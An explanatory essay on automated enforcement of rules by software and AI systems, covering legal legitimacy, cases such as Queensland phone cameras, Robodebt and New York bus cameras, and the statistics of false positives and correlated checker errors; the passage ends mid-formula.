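# Automated enforcement by AI systems: legitimacy, error costs and the evidence so far

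## What automated enforcement is and what makes it legitimate

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect violations of a rule and to start or impose penalties. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are familiar examples. Tax authorities also send penalty notices by computer, welfare agencies have used software to accuse claimants of fraud, online platforms suspend accounts automatically, and environmental regulators use statistical models to choose which sites to inspect. A sanction is any penalty imposed for a violation, such as a fine, a debt notice, a suspension or an order to shut down a plant.

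Governments like these systems because a machine can check every car on a road, while a police officer can check only a few. That reach also makes mistakes more harmful, because a fault in the program recurs in every case it handles. People also disagree about whether an enforcer has the right to penalise anyone this way. This is a question of legitimacy, a word with several meanings.

### A phone fine in seven stages

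In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and software searches the pictures for phones. Fining drivers this way involves seven stages: the rule, detection, identification of the person responsible, decision, sanction, appeal, and correction of the system.

According to the Queensland Government's *Driving and mobile phones*, a driver may not hold a phone or rest it on any part of the body, even in stopped traffic and even if the phone is off. However, a driver who has safely stopped may hold a phone to pay at a drive-through, to get into a car park or to show a digital licence to the police. Drivers past the learner and first provisional stages may also touch a phone in a cradle to skip a song. A picture of a hand on a phone is therefore not enough to show that the driver broke the rule, because that also depends on where the phone was and what the car was doing.

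To detect offences, the cameras take several images of every passing vehicle, covering the number plate and the front seats, according to Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Image-recognition software then checks the images for possible offences, and the system deletes any set in which the software finds none. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments, of which 2.7 million went on to a person, according to Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

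A number plate identifies a car but not its driver, so Queensland relies on a legal presumption. Under section 114 of the *Transport Operations (Road Use Management) Act 1995*, the person in charge of the vehicle is liable even if somebody else committed the offence. In practice, the ticket goes to the registered owner, who has 28 days to formally declare who was driving or that reasonable enquiries failed to identify the driver. An owner who does neither is legally treated as the driver and cannot dispute this later in court (Queensland Law Handbook, 2019), so nobody has to prove who was driving.

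Staff at the private company that runs the cameras look at each suspected offence first. An authorised officer at the Queensland Revenue Office, which administers camera fines, then decides whether to issue one. This is human review, meaning that a person checks the machine's finding before the sanction takes effect. If the officer agrees with the software, the driver gets a A$1,295 fine and four demerit points, which can eventually lead to the loss of their licence. A second phone offence within a year doubles the points.

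Queensland Revenue Office's *About fines in Queensland* describes another 28-day deadline for appeals, by which the recipient must pay, transfer the fine to the actual driver or elect to dispute it in court. Drivers can usually see the photographs online and can send the office a query before going to court. If they do nothing, a state debt registry may add a fee and then suspend their licence or clamp their wheels.

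Drivers never see the stage at which the system is corrected. The transport department runs weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews, and sends the company the revenue office's comments on the software. In September 2023 the department had to announce a fault that had lasted 22 months. The system had been doubling the points for repeat offences of carrying an unbelted passenger without establishing the passenger's age, although Queensland law doubles them only when that passenger is under 16. Until the cameras were introduced in November 2021, police officers enforced seatbelt rules at the roadside, where they could find out how old the passenger was.

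The fault affected 1,842 people on the department's first count, according to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). Of these, 505 had already served a licence suspension they should never have received, and another 121 were still serving one. In *Camera Detected Offence Program*, the transport minister, Bailey (2023), told parliament that an outside firm would review the programme. He maintained that the offences and fines were all correct and only the doubling was wrong. That helps explain why the fault lasted so long, because a driver who appealed against the fine would rightly have lost. The department found the problem by analysing the offences the system had issued.

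### Errors and how rare violations are

A false positive is a finding of violation against someone who complied. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes one from Queensland. A driver named Anthony received an A$1,161 fine and four demerit points for having a phone on his lap, although both images on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount. The software made the mistake and the human reviewers failed to correct it.

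False negatives, the violations that the system misses, are harder to count. Queensland, for example, deletes the images in which the software finds nothing, so no one can check them for missed violations.

The error cost of either kind of mistake is the harm done by the wrong sanction or the missed violation. A wrongly accused driver loses money, points and time, while a driver the system misses stays on the road with a phone in hand. According to the state government, that makes a crash four times as likely.

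How much these errors matter depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all checked cases that are real violations. In mass checking it is usually tiny. iTnews reported in *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* that Queensland issued about 114,000 phone and seatbelt fines in 2024, or roughly one for every 1,800 assessments. That ratio indicates only the order of magnitude of the base rate, because it leaves out missed offences, includes mistaken fines, and can count the same photograph more than once. When compliant drivers outnumber offenders by this much, software that rarely flags a compliant driver can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. Of the 2.7 million assessments that the software passed on for further checking in 2024, about one in 24 ended in a fine. The Queensland Audit Office regards that volume of checking as a safeguard while the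 software improves.

### Four levels of delegation

Queensland keeps people between the machine and the fine. Other enforcers delegate less than that, or a good deal more.

1. The machine flags cases, and a person investigates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried out a model that picks facilities to inspect under the federal hazardous-waste law. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US government advisory body, cites a 47% improvement in detecting violations. A false positive here costs a firm an unnecessary inspection.
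2. The machine recommends a sanction, and a person confirms or rejects it. The Queensland cameras fit best here. The officer receives a suspected offence, with the evidence attached and the penalty already fixed.
3. The machine sanctions unless the person objects. Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. Thousands wrongly lost benefits, as Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, recounts.
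4. The machine sanctions alone. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, charges £100 to anyone who files a tax return late. The notices "are issued automatically", in the words of a government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. About a million people missed the January 2026 deadline, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), in *Missed the Self Assessment deadline* (2026).

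People can also contest an HMRC penalty within 30 days, but only after it has been imposed, so they have to get it cancelled. In Michigan, people had a brief chance to object before the sanction.

These levels describe only the formal arrangement. If an officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the machine is in effect issuing sanctions alone. Karanicolas cautions that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful".

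### Three senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean legal authority, moral justification, or acceptance by the people subject to enforcement. HMRC's late-filing penalties show the difference between the first two. Their legal authority was in doubt for years and is now secure, but people still argue about whether they are morally justified.

A body has legal authority if valid law empowers it to penalise people in the way it does. British tax law from 1970 said that "an officer of the Board" gives the notice requiring a tax return, and without a valid notice there can be no penalty for filing late. The minister pointed out in TheyWorkForYou's transcript *HMRC* that the drafters had a paper system in mind. By the 2010s computers were sending the notices in bulk, and taxpayers began to argue that no officer had given them.

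One of those taxpayers was Peter Marano, who faced late-filing penalties of more than £570,000. HMRC's evidence consisted of a microfiche record and entries from its own computer system. The Upper Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held that this was not enough to show that any officer had authorised the notice or the penalties. He still lost because Parliament had by then passed section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*, which lets HMRC do by computer anything a tax officer may do. The section has effect as if it had "always" been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on the point in court. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal agreed that HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement.

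Parliament made a program of doubtful legality lawful, for past years as well as future ones, by passing a few paragraphs of text. *Income Tax automation challenges* (2020), the policy paper behind section 103, stated that HMRC's systems would stay as they were. But Lady Justice Asplin wrote in the judgment that section 103 is "not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", and the court left open whether it would cover a process with no human involvement. If HMRC replaced its date-checking program with a model that made its own judgments, it might need a new law.

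Moral justification is a separate matter. The think tank Tax Policy Associates (2025) describes the case of Andrea, who had mental health difficulties for many years and never earned enough to owe income tax. HMRC sent her demands for late-filing penalties totalling more than £10,000. The think tank calls this unjust but does not suggest that the computer miscalculated. HMRC does cancel penalties when someone shows a reasonable excuse or did not need to file. This answers part of the complaint, but it relies on a person in Andrea's position to make the case.

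A fine is also easier to defend morally if it prevents deaths than if it only brings in money. The AI phone and seatbelt camera programme in Victoria, another Australian state, has legal powers, but Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that auditors could not determine whether the cameras had improved road safety.

Acceptance is a fact about attitudes, so researchers can measure it. It matters in practice because, as Karanicolas points out, a tax system depends on most people filing without resistance, and people comply more readily with an agency they regard as legitimate. People can also withhold acceptance for bad reasons, as do members of the sovereign citizen movement, Karanicolas's example, who reject the authority of government agencies on spurious grounds. Their rejection makes enforcement harder but has no bearing on whether the agencies act lawfully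 or justly. Compliance also doesn't prove that an enforcer had authority, since hundreds of Queensland drivers served suspensions that had no basis in law.

### Why older systems are evidence about AI, and where the comparison is weak

Many of the best-documented cases of automated enforcement involve no AI in the current sense. A conventional speed camera reads a sensor, HMRC's program compares a date with a deadline, and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, relied on averaging people's income. Engstrom argues that definitions built around sophisticated machine learning miss "highly concerning" forms of automation, many of them low-tech tools that governments have used for decades. The harm done by simple systems supports his argument. He calls both the Michigan system and an algorithm that wrongly took disability benefits from families in Arkansas crude.

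These cases are relevant because most of the seven stages do not depend on how the machine detects a violation. If a neural network replaces a sensor, the owner is still presumed liable, the letter still comes by post, the 28-day period still applies, and the agency keeps whatever interest it had in the revenue. Evidence from older systems about notice, appeals and driver behaviour should therefore apply fairly well to AI systems.

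It carries over badly to detection and to any decision the machine makes. A sensor or a date check applies a test that somebody wrote down, and an engineer can explain its result, whereas a learned model derives its test from examples. Karanicolas lists the weaknesses that follow: performance can drift over time, models tend to handle borderline cases badly, and agency staff may be unable to explain an output. A model trained on past enforcement may also be poor at spotting new kinds of violation. He was writing in 2024 and models have improved a great deal since, so the point about borderline cases is probably the most outdated. An agency would have to test the system it uses for all of these weaknesses.

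Queensland provides an example of each type of error. A learned model misread a picture and reported a phone on Anthony's lap. The doubled demerit points, which affected 1,842 people, came from ordinary rule-following that left out a condition. The simpler component can therefore be the more dangerous one. But a learned model can also recognise things that no fixed sensor could. Engstrom thinks automation both causes error and cures it.

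These differences matter more for safety and environmental rules. Checking whether a tax return was late only requires a date, but deciding whether a factory broke the terms of its permit or ran a process unsafely often takes judgment. Errors in either direction can also do more harm, since a false positive might close a plant that had complied and a false negative might leave a river poisoned. The EPA's model only flags sites for inspectors. Some legal scholars expect delegation to go much further. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, foresees AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little or no supervision, enforcing the law, and observes that this would unsettle theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. The question is how far the evidence supports letting AI systems sanction such violations at scale rather than only flag them, for which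 rules, and with what protection for those wrongly sanctioned.

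## Turning a written rule into a machine test

Before a machine can detect a violation, somebody has to rewrite the rule as a test the machine can run. The written rule almost never contains everything the test needs, so whoever writes the code has to supply the rest. Several of the worst failures of automated enforcement began at this step, even though the equipment worked as its makers intended.

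### What the code has to add

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids driving faster than that, but the machine has only sensor readings, so the programmer needs a measurable proxy for speeding. It could be a single reading, an average over three seconds, or the distance between two cameras divided by the time a car takes to cover it. These tests can give different results for the same driver. Someone who briefly reaches 60 while overtaking fails the first test but probably passes the last.

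The test also needs a tolerance. Sensors have small errors, and most police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). A program needs an exact figure for this margin, which an officer can leave vague. With a 5 mph tolerance on a 55 mph road, the program would ticket a car at 60.1 mph but not one at 59.9 mph.

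Rules also have exceptions, and each exception requires its own data. Ambulances may speed, and a court might forgive a driver who was rushing someone to hospital. A camera that reads number plates can identify an ambulance by checking its plate against a list, but it has no information about a passenger in labour. Queensland's doubled demerit points came from omitting a condition of this sort, the unbelted passenger's age.

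A rule also applies only in certain places and at certain times. An officer at the roadside can read the speed limit sign, but a machine needs a map with the limit for every stretch of road and a calendar of school hours, roadworks and temporary orders. Somebody has to keep both up to date.

Finally, the programmer has to decide what counts as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a car that does 65 for two minutes produces 120 readings over the limit, which could count as one offence or 120. An officer with a radar gun takes only one reading, so the question doesn't come up. Many laws punish a second offence within a year more heavily, so the programmer also has to specify whether the year runs from the offence or from the fine.

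The finished test might issue a ticket if a vehicle's average speed over three seconds exceeds the mapped limit by more than 5 mph, the limit was in force that day, the vehicle is not on a list of ambulances, and it has had no ticket in the past ten minutes. To the law's 55 mph limit, the programmer has added the three-second average, the 5 mph margin, the ten-minute gap, a map, a calendar and the list of ambulances.

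Drafting the law in something closer to code would solve only part of this. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a study of law and computation, uses examples from European traffic regulations to show that numerical rules can have wild mathematical consequences. According to the study, some of those faults could have gone unnoticed in code too.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour, and gave it, with a file of speed limits, to 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

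The researchers divided the students into three groups. They asked one to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave the third a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and explained it aloud.

*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the group that coded the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, although the driver rarely exceeded the speed limit and never by more than 10 mph. The group that coded the intent of the law issued one ticket. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, results across all 52 programs ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

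Part of the gap between 498 and 1 arose because the researchers gave programmers different instructions, so it does not measure how far programmers would disagree if given the same brief. But many people would say they want a machine to "enforce the law as written", and here that instruction led to a result that few police forces would defend. The data also showed the car creeping over the limit on hills while its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to comply.

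The students had no legal training, and they all worked from one drive. Experienced programmers or a current AI model would probably have noticed the counting problem, but they would still have had to pick a number because the law doesn't contain one.

Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under the programs they had written. Almost all said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). One said yes, but only if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

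The researchers also warned governments against handing this work to contractors. Seemingly minor details, such as the tolerance or the counting rule, can change the outcome more than people expect, so the researchers wanted someone with rule-making authority to decide them. They suggested creating a body to set standards for such systems and letting outsiders examine the code.

### Robodebt and the wrong proxy

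Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, failed because it used average income as a proxy for actual fortnightly income. Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. Between 2015 and 2019 the scheme divided such totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported to the welfare agency.

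Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no income.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings reported to the welfare agency | No report needed | A$0 |
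| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

Averaging has produced a false A$13,000 of undeclared income, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Under a simplified income test, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 would therefore cut the payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, someone who owes nothing would be assessed as owing A$5,850.

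The same formula misses real violations. For example, a person on benefits all year might earn A$2,600 in a single fortnight and hide it. Those earnings should have reduced that fortnight's A$550 benefit to zero. Spread over 26 fortnights, they come to A$100 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit under the income test, so the formula shows no debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies, but it goes wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are the people unemployment benefits are meant for. Using the average only as a reason to look into a case might have done little harm. Instead, the scheme treated the averaged figure as correct unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips that were several years old.

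Deanna Amato challenged a debt of this kind, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared it invalid because an average could not establish what she had earned in any particular fortnight. The government had conceded the point. In 2021 Justice Murphy of the same court approved the settlement of a class action and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. It agreed to repay or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation.

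In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. It also blamed the decision to remove people from the process, calling it "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). The claimants reopened their case because of evidence from the inquiry, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

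Better software would not have prevented any of this. The program divided by 26 correctly every time.

### A missing map and an invalid speed limit

In New York, the machine test was a reasonable proxy for the rule, but the map and calendar it relied on were wrong. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts AI cameras on the windscreens of city buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes. On the M79 route, legal parking zones interrupt the bus lane. Nobody had programmed those zones into the system, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. George Han, who parked in them on East 79th Street, received about ten tickets.

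The other fault concerned dates. When cameras start up on a new route, drivers get 60 days of warnings before any fines. The MTA had announced that this period would begin on 16 September 2024 for the Bx35 route and on 30 September for the M79, but the system fined drivers on both routes during it. A warning period exists partly so that the operator can find faults before drivers are fined for them, but the system was already issuing fines on the route where the map was wrong.

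The two faults produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets. More than 870 went to vehicles in legal spots. Many of the others presumably went to drivers who had blocked the lane but should only have received a warning. The city says a person reviews every ticket, yet the reviewers missed these errors. The MTA cancelled all the mistaken tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid.

The bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 tickets since 2019, so the known mistakes are less than 1% of the total. But that average is a poor guide to the risk for any one driver. A gap in a map causes the same error in the same place until someone fixes it, which is how one man got ten tickets.

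On the A20 in south-east London, the problem was the speed limit itself. KentOnline reported that Transport for London, which manages the capital's main roads, cut the limit from 70 and 50 mph to 40 mph between Sidcup and Swanley because of surface water. The lower limit lasted from October 2023 to October 2024, and the Metropolitan Police sent more than 60,000 notices of intended prosecution. John Dunlop, one of the accused drivers, fought his case in court. GB News' *Drivers could have 60,000 fines overturned in landmark legal battle* said beforehand that the case could reverse thousands of convictions.

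The court found the 40 mph limit invalid, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a news summary from November 2026. The summary does not give the court's reasons. Drivers had each received a £100 fine and three penalty points, and some risked losing their licences or jobs. Campaigners had complained about poor signs and alleged that Transport for London had not published the order that created the limit. Politicians raised both complaints in the London Assembly's *Sidcup bypass speed limits need to be investigated* (2025). The Assembly called for an independent investigation then, and again after the ruling in *A20 temporary speed limits need investigating*.

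As far as anyone has shown, the equipment on the A20 measured speeds correctly. But a speed camera is given the limit, in this case 40, and cannot tell from measuring a car whether a valid legal order set that limit. An officer with a radar gun probably would not have known either, but could have stopped only a small fraction of the drivers the equipment caught in a year. The court ruled three years after the limit began, and by then there were 66,000 fines to sort out.

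### When "must" became "may"

A rule can also change after somebody has coded it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since 2018, requires unemployed people on benefits to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Those who fail collect demerit points and eventually enter a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the benefit altogether and must wait four weeks before reapplying. The employment department sets the policy, and an agency called Services Australia runs the payments.

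Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the benefit if the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. This rule was easy to turn into code. An official judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the software then cancelled the payment.

Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for the particular person. The explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a view among Australian commentators that programmers can easily code only those rules that spell out exactly what must happen, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. By that standard, the change to "may" meant that a person had to decide whether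 to cancel.

Nobody changed the software, so it went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it cancelled payments to 964 people, a figure Wong and Mitchell also report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the department ordered a pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The people affected had been living below the poverty line even while they received the benefit.

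According to the department, its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew that the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The department believed that the amendment only described existing practice, so it saw no reason to change anything. Quality checks at both agencies also missed the problem.

A person took part in each of these decisions, but decided only whether to accept the excuse. Once they recorded a failure, the cancellation followed automatically. The Ombudsman found that the system restricted officials' use of their new discretion and led them to overlook it.

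The same 2022 law also required the department to draw up protections for people who use its digital services, covering fairness, transparency and human rights. More than three years later these did not exist, because the department had delayed them to match the government's wider response to the Robodebt inquiry. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The government has since set aside money for compensation. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department (DEWR) promises to remove automated decisions where the law requires it.

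### Whether full enforcement changes the rule

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that there is still a problem even when the code matches the law, the map is complete, and the law is valid and up to date. They argue that lawmakers wrote many rules on the unspoken assumption that officers would enforce them leniently and only some of the time. Enforcing such a rule every time in effect changes the rule people face, although nobody has amended it.

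As a hypothetical example, if the police catch one speeding trip in 500 and the fine is £100, a habitual speeder pays an average of 20p per speeding trip. Cameras that catch every such trip raise that average to £100. A parliament that wanted to keep the old deterrent would have to cut the fine to 20p. Penalty points add to the effect. In Britain, 12 points within three years normally lead to a driving ban, so at three points per offence, a driver who used to get away with speeding for years would reach that total in four trips.

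Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a driver is guilty whether or not they intended to speed. The Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that lawmakers may accept such harsh rules partly because they hope some breaches will go undetected.

The argument also covers mercy in individual cases. An officer can hear an explanation and let someone go, while a programmer has to foresee every deserving case. Hartzog told Ars Technica, "There's law on the books and law on the street." He and his colleagues propose conserving inefficiency, which means that if a government automates one part of enforcement, such as surveillance, it should deliberately keep people and delay in another, such as the decision to punish. They also worry that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, which is a serious objection to automating the laws on protest but seems to have little relevance to bus lanes.

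Officers' discretion is itself unequal. Two people drive past the same officer at the same speed, and the one who gets off with a warning may be more charming, or look more like the officer's idea of a respectable citizen. Such preferences also amount to a rule nobody enacted, and the people they disadvantage have trouble proving that it exists. Hartzog and colleagues grant that consistent automated decisions can reduce bias in enforcement. Automation does not remove the inequality entirely, because somebody still chooses which roads get cameras, but the public can at least check where the cameras are.

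The reply seems right about tolerances. An enforcer can write a 5 mph margin into the code, publish it and apply it to everyone, and parliament can lower the fine to reflect the much higher chance of getting caught. Neither step depends on an officer's mood. If parliament leaves the fine unchanged, the expected punishment for speeding rises without a vote.

The reply is weaker where the facts of a case matter. No list of exceptions would have covered every job seeker with a good reason to keep their benefit, which is presumably why Parliament wrote "may". Discretion over where to look can also be valuable, as it was for pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India. An enforcer that automates the first decision can still leave room for judgement afterwards if people can get their case in front of someone. Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion when Hartzog and Conti presented the speeding experiment,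 drew a lesson from automatic copyright takedowns on sites like YouTube, which often remove legitimate material. Robohub reported that he thought appealing should be as easy as the takedown.

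## The arithmetic of wrong sanctions and missed violations

Even a test that matches the law makes mistakes, because software misreads pictures and sensors drift. The share of its accusations that are false depends on the base rate, b, and two other numbers. The detection rate, d, is the share of violations that the test flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of compliant cases that it flags.

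### How half the findings can be wrong

In N checks there are bN violations, of which the machine flags bdN. There are also (1 − b)N compliant cases, of which it flags (1 − b)fN. Dividing the wrong findings by all findings gives the false discovery rate, and N cancels out:

false discovery rate = (1 − b)f / [bd + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a camera network makes 100 million checks a year, and 0.1% of them involve a real violation. The software detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant cases. It catches 95,000 of the 100,000 violations and misses 5,000. It also flags 99,900 of the 99.9 million compliant cases. The software is correct in 99.9% of checks, but 51% of the cases it flags are compliant.

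Even software that caught every violation would lower the false discovery rate only from 51% to 50%, whereas a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would lower it to below 10%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer intrusions. Real intrusions are so rare that the false alarm rate limits the software's performance.

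The base rate can matter more than the quality of the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review, calculates the results of giving one test to two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on where the examiners set the pass mark. In a group of security staff that included ten spies, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence of guilt when police test only people they already suspect than when an enforcer tests everyone.

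The base rate also changes over time. If the cameras work and drivers commit half as many violations, the same software in the example makes 47,500 right findings and 99,950 wrong ones, so 68% of its accusations are false. An enforcer should expect the share of false accusations to rise as its programme succeeds, unless it also reduces the false positive rate.

Ordinary testing may not show whether the false positive rate is low enough. Suppose the developer runs the software on 10,000 images of compliant drivers and it flags none of them. Software with a false positive rate of 0.03% would pass that test about one time in 20, and about a quarter of its findings would be wrong on the roads in the example.

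### When a second check repeats the mistake

The obvious remedy is to check each finding again before penalising anyone. Suppose another model or a person checks the 194,900 findings and keeps 98% of the right ones. The result then depends on how many of the wrong ones pass the check.

| | Right findings | Wrong findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 95,000 | 99,900 | 51% |
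| Second check passes 1% of the mistakes | 93,100 | 999 | 1% |
| Second check passes half of the mistakes | 93,100 | 49,950 | 35% |

A checker with the same average accuracy could produce either of the last two rows. Suppose it would wrongly flag 1% of all compliant cases, or 999,000 cases. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, it confirms 1% of the software's wrong flags. It confirms half of them if just 5% of its 999,000 potential mistakes fall on cases the software also wrongly flagged.

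Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula. If two checkers have error rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap from shared blind spots. In the camera example, e₁ is 0.1% and e₂ is 1%. If the checkers' errors were independent, both would be wrong in one compliant case in 100,000. A correlation of only 0.16 raises that to one in 2,000, the case shown in the 35% row of the table.

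Gorbett and colleagues' evidence gives less support to the idea that correlation matters most. They had 15 AI models judge whether claims were true and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors. In one set of tests, pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims.

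The difference comes from how common errors are. If two checkers each get 20% of cases wrong, chance alone makes them both wrong in 4% of cases, and a correlation of 0.3 adds another 4.8 percentage points. In that situation, improving either checker's accuracy is well worth doing. In the camera example errors are rare, so very few overlap by chance, and correlation accounts for about 98% of the shared mistakes. Mass enforcement needs very low false positive rates, so it is much closer to the camera example.

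AI models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes.

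Those models are no longer the best available, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Some of the correlation may arise because strong models fail mainly on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key.

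Conventional programs have the same weakness. In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 separate versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version succeeded on more than 99% of a million test cases, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict. Some of the students had made the same geometry mistake, overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

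Two checkers that rely on the same faulty information will share errors, even if they work differently. A second program that divided annual income by 26 would have confirmed every Robodebt calculation. A second model using the New York bus cameras' map, with its missing parking zones, would have approved the same tickets. A check that uses different evidence, such as a payslip or a photograph of the parking sign, is much more likely to find the mistake. An enforcer can also test the second checker on cases the software is known to have got wrong. The number of those errors it misses is a more useful measure than its average accuracy.

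### How certain an enforcer should be

However many checks it runs, an enforcer will still face cases in which a violation is likely but not certain. Let p be the probability that the person broke the rule, Cw the cost of a wrong sanction and Cm the cost of a missed violation. Imposing the sanction does unjustified harm only if the person complied, so its expected error cost is (1 − p)Cw. Doing nothing has an expected error cost of pCm. The sanction is the less costly choice when (1 − p)Cw is smaller than pCm, which rearranges to

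p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If a wrong sanction is nine times as bad as a missed violation (Cw = 9, Cm = 1), the enforcer should act only when it is more than 90% sure. In the camera example, a finding from the software alone has a 49% chance of being right, which is too low to justify a fine. A second check whose errors are unrelated to the software's raises the chance to 99%, which is high enough. If the second check misses half of the software's mistakes, the chance rises only to 65%, which is still too low for a fine.

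If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a wrong sanction, Cw is 1, Cm is 99, and the threshold drops to 1%. Of the people who only just reach it, 99 in 100 are innocent. Under the formula, sanctioning them is still justified, because catching the one violator prevents as much harm as the 99 wrong sanctions cause. This reasoning might justify briefly pausing work at a plant that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be very hard to defend as a reason to fine somebody, since a fine is also a declaration that the person did wrong.

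The threshold therefore depends on what the enforcer is about to do. If an unnecessary inspection is a twentieth as bad as a missed violation, an inspection is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5%. The same evidence could be much too weak for a fine, let alone a closure. The National Research Council similarly reasoned that a low threshold for suspicion makes sense where false positives do little harm, and that the case for one grows with the damage a missed spy could do. An enforcer can respond to a doubtful finding by gathering better evidence before it penalises anyone.

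The formula uses the actual probability of a violation, which may differ from the software's confidence score. A model that gives a photograph a score of 95% may have been trained on photographs in which half the drivers held phones. If only one driver in 1,000 holds a phone on the road being monitored, the true probability could be much lower.

### How wrong sanctions affect the incentive to comply

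The threshold formula takes people's behaviour as given, but the main purpose of most sanctions is to change behaviour. Suppose someone would gain g by breaking a rule. Violators face a probability q₁ of a sanction of size s, and people who comply face a smaller probability q₀ of the same sanction. Breaking the rule is worth g − q₁s on average, while complying is worth −q₀s. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will therefore break the rule when

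g > (q₁ − q₀)s

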